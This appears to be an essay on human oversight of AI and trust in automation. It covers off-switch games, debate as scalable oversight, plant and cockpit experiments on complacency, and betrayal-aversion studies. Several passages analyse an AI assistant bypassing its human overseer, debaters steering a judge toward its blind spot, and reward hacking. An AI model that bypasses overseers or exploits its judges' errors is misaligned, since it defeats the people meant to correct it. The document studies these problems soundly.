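With these stakes, waiting is worthwhile only if the clerk is more than about 2.1 times as likely to stop a wrong payment as a correct one. The clerk in the fourth row stops wrong payments more often than correct ones, but falls short of that ratio.

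The general rule follows from splitting the value of waiting in two:

E[π(u)u] = E[π(u)]E[u] + Cov(π(u), u)

The first term is what a human would add by permitting actions at random at the same overall rate. The second, the covariance, is positive if the human tends to permit better actions more often. When E[u] is positive, waiting beats acting if the covariance is larger than (1 − E[π(u)])E[u], the expected utility lost by stopping actions at random at the same rate. The formula does not depend on how the human decides. A clerk who stops invoices because they "look funny" adds as much value as one who works out the expected loss, provided they stop the same invoices. But the covariance depends on the size of u, so one missed disaster can outweigh many small catches.

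### Noisy and uninformed humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who makes mistakes, using the curve

π(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

When β is close to 0, the human is rational, and when it is very large, the human chooses almost at random. In between, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If β is 10, the clerk blocks 27% of correct payments but lets through only about one in 8,000 wrong ones, and waiting is worth 6.9.

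If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best choice alone is

Δ = σ²E[π′(u)] − |μ|Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the covariance again, in the form it takes for a normal distribution. It shrinks as the robot becomes surer of u, so a confident robot should wait only for a reliable human. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot is certain of u, waiting can't help at all, and any chance of a wrong answer makes it worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same conclusion for a robot that learns from the human's stated preferences, when the human sometimes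 chooses wrongly between options of similar value.

This noisy human still calculates, but unreliably. A clerk who has stopped reading invoices will approve a ruinous payment as readily as a trivial one. The curve can't represent this habit of approving nearly everything, because it models indifference to the stakes only as a coin toss, which would block half of all payments. Designers can't fully compensate by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

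The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old kind or the new. All four combinations are equally likely:

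| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and permit on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. So even with a perfectly rational human, the best policy sometimes bypasses the human. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. They prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, but that is a demanding condition for someone overseeing a very capable system.

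Another approach is to change the robot's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee that the robot stays open to correction in an adapted version of the off-switch game. Even with this guarantee, a human still has to know when to switch the robot off.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave more true and useful information, and training rewards each system only for winning.

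For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the passport problem once a debater raises it, not think of it unprompted.

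The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle only easy questions alone. But with two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

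Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, points to a half with a wrong count. They then split that half the same way. After about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

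The judge in a debate weighs no gains or losses. In the first test of debate, the judge was an image classifier, not a person, and it had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

But the judge must be right about the final step, and the debaters choose which step that is. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100, and the judge is right about every number except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. Alice can claim there are 26 primes instead of 25 and tell the truth about every number except 91. Bob can only lead the argument to 91, where the judge will side with Alice. Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, would like to assume that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that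 we don't know which. They look for debate rules that would still work under that assumption.

Non-instrumental trust could be one source of such errors. If the judge sides with whichever debater seems more sincere, training rewards debaters for seeming sincere. If the judge backs the same debater whatever the two say, the debaters learn nothing from the verdicts, just as the robot learns nothing from a human with a fixed q.

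### Testing people as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could settle this. They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it. Debate might help a biased judge who is willing to adjust reach better answers than they could alone, but it might leave one who welcomes flattering evidence more biased than before. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of judge ability, but did not know whether people were above it.

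"AI safety via debate" proposed using human debaters because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. In an informal trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

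Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a story, but its own debates did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists three differences that might explain this: the 2023 debates were longer, their judges could not see the story, and the judges could ask questions.

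Two more recent studies used AI debaters and judges with strong or mistaken prior beliefs. Both compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person judged one topic, and about half began with a false belief about it, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

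| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues' session counts imply that judges with a single adviser ended up agreeing with it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so their agreement depended only weakly on whether it was right. If the clerk permitted correct and wrong payments at those rates, waiting would be worth about 5.2, barely more than the 5 from acting alone. Mainstream judges did worse after consultancy, falling from 63.4% to 56.0%, while sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate helped both groups by about seven points.

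The main gain in Carro and colleagues' study is larger but less certain. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may just be drift back towards 50%. A separate group, who read a debate before discussing it with other people, provides some reassurance. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further. Combining judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

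The example of 91 becomes a serious problem when debaters are trained against the people judging them, which neither study did. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but with a weaker AI model as the judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing the task properly. But they think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict what debaters can do, and they warn that human judges may fail differently. The human experiments therefore show that debate can help people who make ordinary mistakes, but not whether it would still help if debaters had learned which mistakes people make.

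### Where calculation is needed

The human in the off-switch game has to calculate less often than the game's language of utility suggests. The guarantee that waiting is never worse does require her to decide perfectly, but she already knows u, so she only has to notice whether it is positive. The weaker result, that waiting is often worthwhile, requires only that her permission depend enough on u. She must calculate when she is uncertain, as in the file-deletion example, where she has to average the possible gains and losses. She should also take into account that the assistant asks only about new code.

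Debate involves no such weighing, but it requires more accuracy from the judge, because a debater can steer every argument towards the one kind of claim that the judge gets wrong. In the off-switch game, a clerk who misses one kind of bad payment can still be worth waiting for.

Relational, institutional or habitual trust is compatible with both the off-switch game and debate if the overseer's answer still depends on the case. To check whether it does, designers need to know how often overseers approve good proposals and how often they approve bad ones, because an overall approval rate combines the two. One way to measure this is to plant known errors.

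## Operators of simulated plants and cockpits

In the 1980s researchers began planting faults in simulated factories, and later in simulated cockpits, to see how their operators would respond. Operators often worked with the same machine for hours, long enough to form habits. The faults were simple enough for us to work out roughly what a calculating operator would have done.

### Turning trust into a rating

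Bonnie Muir argued in 1987 that theories of trust between people could also describe trust in machines. As Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Muir combined two existing theories. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as the expectation that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will perform their roles competently, and that they will put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had proposed that trust in close relationships begins with predictability, as partners learn each other's behaviour, and develops into dependability, a judgement about what the partner is like as a person. They thought it eventually became faith, a sense of security that lets people "go beyond the available evidence".

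Faith of this sort is non-instrumental trust, or very close to it, and Barber's expectation about duty resembles relational trust. But both changed a good deal when they were adapted for a questionnaire about a pump. In the version that Jieun Lee adapted from the original experiments, the question about faith asks how far the pump will be able to cope with other states of the system in future. The questions about responsibility ask whether the pump does the task it was designed for and keeps the right volume of milk in the system. All of these can be answered by calculation, because they concern only how well the pump works or will work. An operator who gives the pump a high score for faith may simply expect it to keep working.

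### Faults in a milk plant

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported experiments with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. The version that Jieun Lee later copied had six participants, all male engineering students. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 °C counted as output, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the vat. Operators controlled the heater by hand, but could set the pump's speed themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. The researchers made the pump deviate from its set speed or made its display show the wrong speed. Some errors were constant and others random. Operators then rated their trust by marking a line.

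Their ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate equipment. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. When they distrusted it, they did the work by hand.

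A purely calculating operator would do most of this. A fault in the pump's control is better evidence about the pump's display than about the heater, and there is less to gain from watching a machine that seldom fails. Even a harmless error might be a warning of a harmful one. But a calculating operator should eventually stop worrying about an error after seeing that it did no harm in run after run.

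Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba and analysed the results of nine, because the other three let the vat run dry and crashed the plant. Each participant worked through all nine combinations of control and display errors. These are the averages for each type of error, with trust rated out of 100 and the score giving the percentage of milk pasteurised successfully:

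| | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pump follows its setting exactly | 80 | 95 |
| Pump runs 10% too fast | 76 | 91 |
| Pump's speed varies at random | 80 | 95 |
| Display is accurate | 83 | 94 |
| Display reads 10% too high | 79 | 94 |
| Display varies at random | 75 | 93 |

An erratic display lowered trust by eight points and the score by about one. A pump that ran too fast lowered the score by about four points, but its effect on trust was too small to distinguish from chance. Jieun Lee also found, in a second replication with engineering students, that display errors affected overall trust and control errors affected the score.

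So trust did not closely follow how much harm the faults did. The operators may still have been calculating that harm, but from poor evidence, as Hardin's account allows. They saw the pump largely through its display, where a jumping number is obvious and a steady 10% error is not. Nine of the 12 participants in the first replication said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't tell control errors from display errors. The difficulty for designers is that a visible but harmless fault can reduce trust in a system more than a damaging fault that operators can't see.

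### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who doubts the automatic controller still has to decide whether to take over, and that depends on how well the operator would do by hand. In 1992, Lee and Moray proposed a model in which operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the controller with their confidence in their own ability. (John Lee later co-wrote "Trust in Automation".) In a further experiment, published in 1994, Lee and Moray found that people generally used automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when the reverse was true.

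An operator who only calculated expected outcomes would follow almost the same rule. If success is equally good and failure equally bad under manual and automatic control, she should choose whichever is more likely to succeed. She should use a controller that is right 70% of the time if she would manage only 60%, and reject one that is right 95% of the time if she would manage 98%. Higher stakes don't change this choice, though they do affect how carefully she should check afterwards. She can therefore sensibly rely heavily on a controller she distrusts if she has even less faith in her own abilities.

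Later evidence gives this rule only limited support. In her second replication, Jieun Lee compared trust with self-confidence across 90 sessions. Participants left the pump on automatic 31% of the time in sessions where their trust was higher, and 25% in sessions where their self-confidence was higher. They did make far fewer manual adjustments when trust was higher, averaging 19 compared with 45. But the 90 sessions came from only ten people, whose use of automatic control varied widely, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. Ratings of trust alone correlated modestly with automatic control in the first replication (0.31) and hardly at all in the second (0.09).

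Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. Trust guided how people allocated tasks in both cases, but less strongly with human partners. This suggests that people consider something besides expected performance when they hand work to another person. It also suggests that operators' trust in the pump was largely a calculation of how well it would perform, even though the questionnaire used to measure that trust was derived from research on close relationships.

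An operator's self-confidence depends on her past choices. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators to take over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill they will need in an emergency. An operator who calculates only the next hour's results may be right to use the automatic controller every time, until she can no longer control the process well by hand. If she looks further ahead, she will sometimes accept a slightly worse result to stay in practice.

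### What carries over from the past

Lee and Moray also used time-series analysis to study how trust changes from one run of the plant to the next. Their "trust transfer function" predicts present trust from past trust, the plant's performance and any faults. Leaving out some terms for delayed effects, it looks like this:

T(t) = aT(t − 1) + bP(t) − cF(t)

Here T(t) is trust on run t, P(t) is performance and F(t) is the size of the fault. The numbers a, b and c, which the researchers estimate from the data, set the strength of each influence. If a were 0.6, for example, a fault that lowered trust by 20 points would leave it 12 points lower on the next run, then about seven, then about four, provided nothing else went wrong.

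It is tempting to read the first term as habit, since people seem to trust today partly because they trusted yesterday. But a sensible learner produces the same pattern. Suppose an operator keeps a running estimate R of how well the controller works, and after each run moves it a fraction k of the way towards the latest result, X:

R(t) = (1 − k)R(t − 1) + kX(t)

With k at 0.4, the old estimate has a weight of 0.6, as in the example. Under standard statistical assumptions, a rule of this form gives the best possible forecast when a system's reliability drifts over time and any single run is a noisy guide to it. An operator who forgot all earlier runs would make less accurate forecasts.

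To separate learning from habit, an experiment would have to change how well past performance predicts future performance. If an engineer replaces the pump and the operator believes it has been replaced, an operator who is learning should lose most of the distrust immediately, because the old pump's faults are no evidence about the new one. If the controller becomes erratic, that operator should give recent runs more weight. An operator whose trust has become fixed would respond to neither change.

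Lee and Moray's operators learned something about the faults. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and began to recover even while the fault continued, though not to its earlier level. This recovery makes sense if operators were learning how to compensate. For example, if a pump always runs 10% fast, an operator can set it about 9% lower.

Carry-over in behaviour is better evidence of habit. Lee and Moray's 1994 model predicted how much operators would use automatic control from their past use of it, the gap between their trust and self-confidence, and their general bias towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for about 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of three controllers. Past use helped to predict present use even after accounting for operators' trust in the controller and confidence in themselves. An operator who decided purely by calculation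 should make the same choice whether or not she remembered her last one, provided her beliefs were the same.

Still, there are other explanations. Changing modes takes effort, which may not be worth it for a small improvement. Ratings are also a rough measure of belief, and past behaviour may reveal some of what they miss. Jieun Lee's first replication has the same ambiguity. Three people always ran the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic, despite nine combinations of faults. That looks like habit, but changing modes may not have helped, because the faults affected how the pump responded to its setting, apparently in both modes. A better test would put a serious fault in only one mode, tell operators about it, and record who kept using that mode.

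### Failures that operators missed

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

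For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for the people whose automation varied.

Drawing on older research on vigilance, Bainbridge had argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. On that view, operators miss failures because their attention is limited, whatever they believe about the machine. But in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had nothing to do but monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the machine's reliability was constant. The sessions may have been too short to exhaust their attention, however.

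An operator who calculates whether checking is worthwhile would also watch the automation less when she has other tasks, because looking at the gauges takes attention away from those tasks. She would have reason to look more often at a system whose reliability keeps changing, since each look also helps her find out how well it is currently working. The behavior of people whose automation stayed at low reliability is harder to explain this way, because a consistently poor system needs constant checking.

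### How often an operator should check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures cannot by themselves show complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher must first specify how often the operator should have checked, and then show that the operator checked less often.

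Here is an invented example of how to work out such a rate. A pump develops a fault on average once every 50 hours, at random, and wastes 100 litres of milk an hour until the operator notices. Each check always reveals a fault, but it takes her away from other work, which costs the equivalent of one litre. Let c be the cost of a check, λ the number of faults per hour, h the hourly loss from an unnoticed fault, and T the number of hours between checks. A fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so if faults are rare,

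cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / λh)

In the example this is √(2 / (0.02 × 100)), or one hour.

| Time between checks | Cost of checking (litres per hour) | Milk lost to faults (litres per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 hour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
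| 3 hours | 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

If checking once an hour is optimal, an operator who checks every three hours is complacent. One who checks every 20 minutes wastes just as much, although she finds faults much sooner and would look like the best operator in an experiment that counted only missed failures. If an experimenter allows ten minutes to notice each fault, the optimal operator will catch only one in six.

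The formula also shows how an operator who calculates should respond to changes. If the pump becomes four times as reliable, she should check half as often, every two hours. If a fault wastes ten times as much milk, she should check about every 19 minutes. An operator who still checked every hour after learning of either change would be acting from habit. Designers who want more frequent checks can make each check quicker, for example by putting the pump's reading next to the work that competes with it, whereas a general instruction to stay alert changes none of the quantities in the formula.

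Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated an optimal checking strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and compared it with existing data on how people monitored. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, so the defence that operators sample optimally does not fully hold for them. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if experience had made them complacent. In this model, unlike in the milk example, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on which losses the researcher includes, and detection rates alone are not enough to settle the question.

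### What later studies have upheld

One of the best-known findings about trust in machines has held up badly. Muir and Moray found that faith was the best predictor of operators' overall trust at first, followed later by dependability and finally by predictability. They had expected the reverse order, which Rempel and colleagues had described. Other researchers often cited the finding as a difference between trusting machines and trusting people, because operators seemed to begin with faith.

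Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, found instead that dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT's catalogue of replications records this as a failed replication. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reported two more experiments that pointed to dependability. These studies are not fully independent, because the research teams overlap and Jieun Lee's thesis draws on some of the same work. In the thesis, however, faith was the best predictor among the engineering students at the end of training.

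The replications differed from the original in ways that might matter. Operators could earn a bonus in the original but not in Jieun Lee's replications. They used automatic control about 12% of the time in the original, compared with 64% in the first replication and 27% in the second. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but cautions that culture and missing details of the original plant could also explain the differences.

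The new result may not reveal much about trust. The questionnaire measures dependability by asking how much you can count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how much you trust the pump. Most people would struggle to say how these questions differ, so similar answers are unsurprising. With so few participants and such similar ratings, neither the original order nor its replacement is a reliable basis for design.

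The broader claim that operators' trust responds to a machine's behaviour has more support. In both of Jieun Lee's replications, erratic displays lowered trust. In her driving-simulator experiment, trust fell after a system failure and recovered once people had experienced error-free driving. This is what we would expect if people learn from evidence, but it does not show that they weigh that evidence against the stakes.

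Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency in 2010, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for an operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Much of the evidence consists of failures that operators missed, so Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies.

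## Experiments on betrayal, respect and human-like machines

Muir used the vocabulary of close relationships to study trust in pumps, but the ratings mostly measured performance. Such ratings miss the feeling of betrayal, which is where the philosophers behind the relational account of trust started. People can feel betrayed when someone they trust fails them, but they don't feel betrayed by a coin. If overseers have such feelings toward AI systems, error rates and stakes will only partly predict what the overseers approve.

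### From goodwill to commitment

Annette Baier made the contrast between betrayal and disappointment central to her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. People who rely only on one another's habits, fears or vanity, as Kant's neighbours relied on his punctuality, may be disappointed when their prediction fails, but they aren't betrayed. For Baier, trust can be betrayed because it depends on the other person's goodwill. The truster accepts being vulnerable to ill will or indifference but doesn't expect either. Trusting also gives the other person some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has exceeded those limits and failed as a babysitter, even if the intention was kind.

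People can depend on someone's goodwill without trusting them, which is a problem for this account. Richard Holton gave the example of a confidence trickster, who counts on the victim's kindness but does not trust the victim.

In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Karen Jones kept goodwill as part of trust but treated trust more like an emotion. Jones described it as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter at hand, together with an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Like other emotions, this optimism affects what people notice and how they interpret it. For example, someone whose trusted friend is accused of theft looks for an innocent explanation first. An overseer who trusted a system in this way would tend to excuse its errors.

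Onora O'Neill gave a good counterexample to accounts of trust based on goodwill. A patient can trust a doctor to exercise proper professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds the patient irritating. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement but kept the idea that a trustworthy person responds to being counted on.

Holton's own account, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), also explains trust without appealing to goodwill. It uses Peter Strawson's idea of the participant stance, in which we treat someone as a person we can resent or thank rather than as an object to predict and manage. Holton argued that to trust people is to rely on them from within that stance. In a drama-class exercise, you close your eyes and let yourself fall, and your classmates catch you. Holton thought you could decide to trust them without first believing they would catch you. If so, trust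 can come before any estimate of Coleman's p.

Katherine Hawley objected that this still counts too much as trust. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch, and you plan on eating the leftovers. You rely on the colleague and regard them as a person, but you would have no reason to feel betrayed if they were hungry one day and left nothing. Hawley argued in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that the missing element is a commitment. On this account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Distrust is the same belief without the reliance. Neither attitude makes sense when there is no commitment.

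It is hard to say what counts as a commitment. Friends trust each other to do many things they never promised to do, so Hawley allowed for unspoken commitments that come with roles and shared habits. The more broadly we define commitment, the greater the risk that we infer a commitment from the feeling of betrayal it was supposed to explain. Hawley's version is still the easiest to apply to the accounts office, because the vendor's contract lists the vendor's commitments.

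### Better odds from a person than from an urn

If betrayal is worse than bad luck, people should demand better odds from a person than from a lottery with the same prizes. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested this with 145 students. The first player could take $10 for certain or take a chance on getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second player chose between splitting $30 evenly and keeping $22, which left the first player $8. In another version, a draw from an urn decided between the same two outcomes, and the second player still received a share but had no say. In a third, the first player faced the same gamble without a second player.

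First players named the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would gamble. If the actual probability was at least that high, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise they got $10. The actual probability was 29% in every version, because nine of the 31 second players in the trust game chose the even split and the researchers filled the urn to match. In Coleman's terms, the gain is $5 and the loss $2, so a risk-neutral player who cared only about their own money would have named 2/7, or about 29%.

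| What decides the outcome | Average minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The second player | 54% | 50% |
| The urn, with a second player receiving money | 32% | 29% |
| The urn, with no second player | 37% | 30% |

People facing the urn accepted close to the break-even odds, while people facing a person wanted much better odds. A risk-neutral player who requires odds of at least 54% is treating $8 from someone who has betrayed them as worth only about $4.13. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal aversion*, later reported the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

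Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain this result by adding a cost of betrayal to an ordinary expected-utility equation. Someone who hates being betrayed can weigh that cost like any other, so the result does not show that people stop calculating when they trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also acknowledge that people might dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character, and that their data cannot separate these explanations.

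Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, offered another explanation. The first players named the lowest probability they would accept before learning the actual one, and people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Bohnet and Zeckhauser had argued that this could not matter, since a player's minimum is the same whatever the actual probability is. Li and colleagues replied that this argument holds only for people who maximise expected utility, which most participants in experiments do not.

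They then offered 248 students bets on one of three things: the letter on a card from a deck whose mix of letters was unknown, a partner's choice among three snacks, or a partner's choice among three ways of dividing money, one of them selfish. For each bet, they found the known chance of winning €15 that a student considered just as good. Students were no more averse to betting on the division of money than on the snacks, but they were less sensitive to the odds when they did. On the researchers' index, when the odds changed, the value students put on a bet changed about 80% as much as it should have for cards or snacks, and 72% as much for the division of money.

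These were side bets, and a student could win one by correctly predicting that the partner was selfish. They may therefore be a better measure of how people handle uncertainty about a betrayal than of how much being betrayed hurts. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, which used a design meant to separate betrayal aversion from other causes such as loss aversion, found evidence of betrayal aversion. Li and colleagues cite other studies that found none, including one that compared human betrayals with a computer's random decisions. Betrayal aversion probably exists in some settings, but the estimate of 54% depends too much on one unusual question to use as a general measure.

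### Trusting people out of respect

David Dunning and colleagues have argued nearly the opposite, that people trust strangers more than the odds justify. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning let players keep $5 or hand it to another person for a chance of getting $10 back. They told players that the chance of meeting a trustworthy person was either 46% or 80%, and also offered them a lottery. Handing over the money returns $4.60 on average at 46% and $8 at 80%, so a risk-neutral player interested only in the money would keep the $5 in the first case and hand it over in the second.

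In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) reported two further studies with 841 participants. They made sure that participants' estimates of their chance of winning had the same average and spread in the trust game as in the lottery. People were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery.

In *Trust at Zero Acquaintance*, a set of six studies published in 2014, Dunning and colleagues argued that people trust strangers partly because a social norm requires them to respect a stranger's character by acting as if the stranger were honest, even when they privately doubt it. Participants thought they should trust, and feelings such as guilt and anxiety about refusing accounted for a good part of the excess trust. Far fewer people took the risk when the researchers changed the game so that the other person's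 character was no longer at issue. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer later restated the argument in *Trust versus Rationality*, where they accept that self-interest explains some trust between strangers but not all of it.

An economist can also include guilt in the calculation. With a 46% chance, handing over the money costs 40 cents on average, so anyone who would pay more than 40 cents to avoid insulting a stranger should do it. But such a person should still respond to the odds. Sonsino, Shifrin and Lahav (2017), in *Disentangling trust from risk-taking*, compared trust with lotteries in six scenarios and found that expected returns influenced trust significantly less than they influenced lottery choices. Investors gave up 5% of their expected payoff to trust anonymous recipients. This looks more like non-instrumental trust than betrayal aversion does, though people who respond weakly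 to the odds still give them some weight.

A taste for risk is unlikely to explain why people trust strangers, because it should also show up in the matched lotteries. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also cite two studies in which people's choices between financial gambles did not predict whether they trusted others.

Demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researcher wants to see, are harder to rule out. Participants may feel pressure to hand $5 to a stranger because it looks generous, and a matched lottery doesn't control for this because refusing a lottery ticket doesn't make anyone look mean. This pressure can't easily explain Bohnet and Zeckhauser's result, since a wish to look trusting should have lowered the odds people demanded, but it could explain part of Dunning's. However, wanting to look decent in front of an observer is similar to following a norm, and overseers often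 work in front of colleagues.

Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues raised a more direct objection in 2011. If trusting were a norm, people should expect others to punish those who refuse to trust. In their survey, participants expected most people to punish someone who betrayed trust but not someone who declined to trust. Dunning's norm may therefore work through people's own discomfort, with little enforcement by anyone else.

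### Machines as partners

An overseer may check a colleague's work less often out of respect. A clerk who opens an invoice to check software's work insults no one, but the same norm of respect could still influence the clerk if people treat machines a little like people.

There is reasonable evidence that people respond to machines in some of the ways they respond to other people. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people apply social rules to machines, perceive personalities in computers and shift their moral judgements towards those of AI avatars. In one study it cites, people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The paper also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere.

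Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people's stated trust did not match their reliance. People said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

Researchers have also used machines as the second player in trust games. In 2020 Eric Schniter and colleagues reported an experiment with robots that they had programmed to return money as people had done in the same situation. Participants invested about as much in robots as in humans, but their social emotions afterwards differed. The equal investment could mean that people treat robots as social partners, or only that they calculated the odds, which were the same for both. The difference in emotions suggests that the robots were not full substitutes for people. Everett and colleagues add that an AI system is unlikely to value money as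 a person does, so it gives up nothing by returning it, and the game loses much of its point.

How trust changes after a machine makes mistakes matters more for oversight. In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave participants gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants faced more uncertainty. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences between them largely disappeared.

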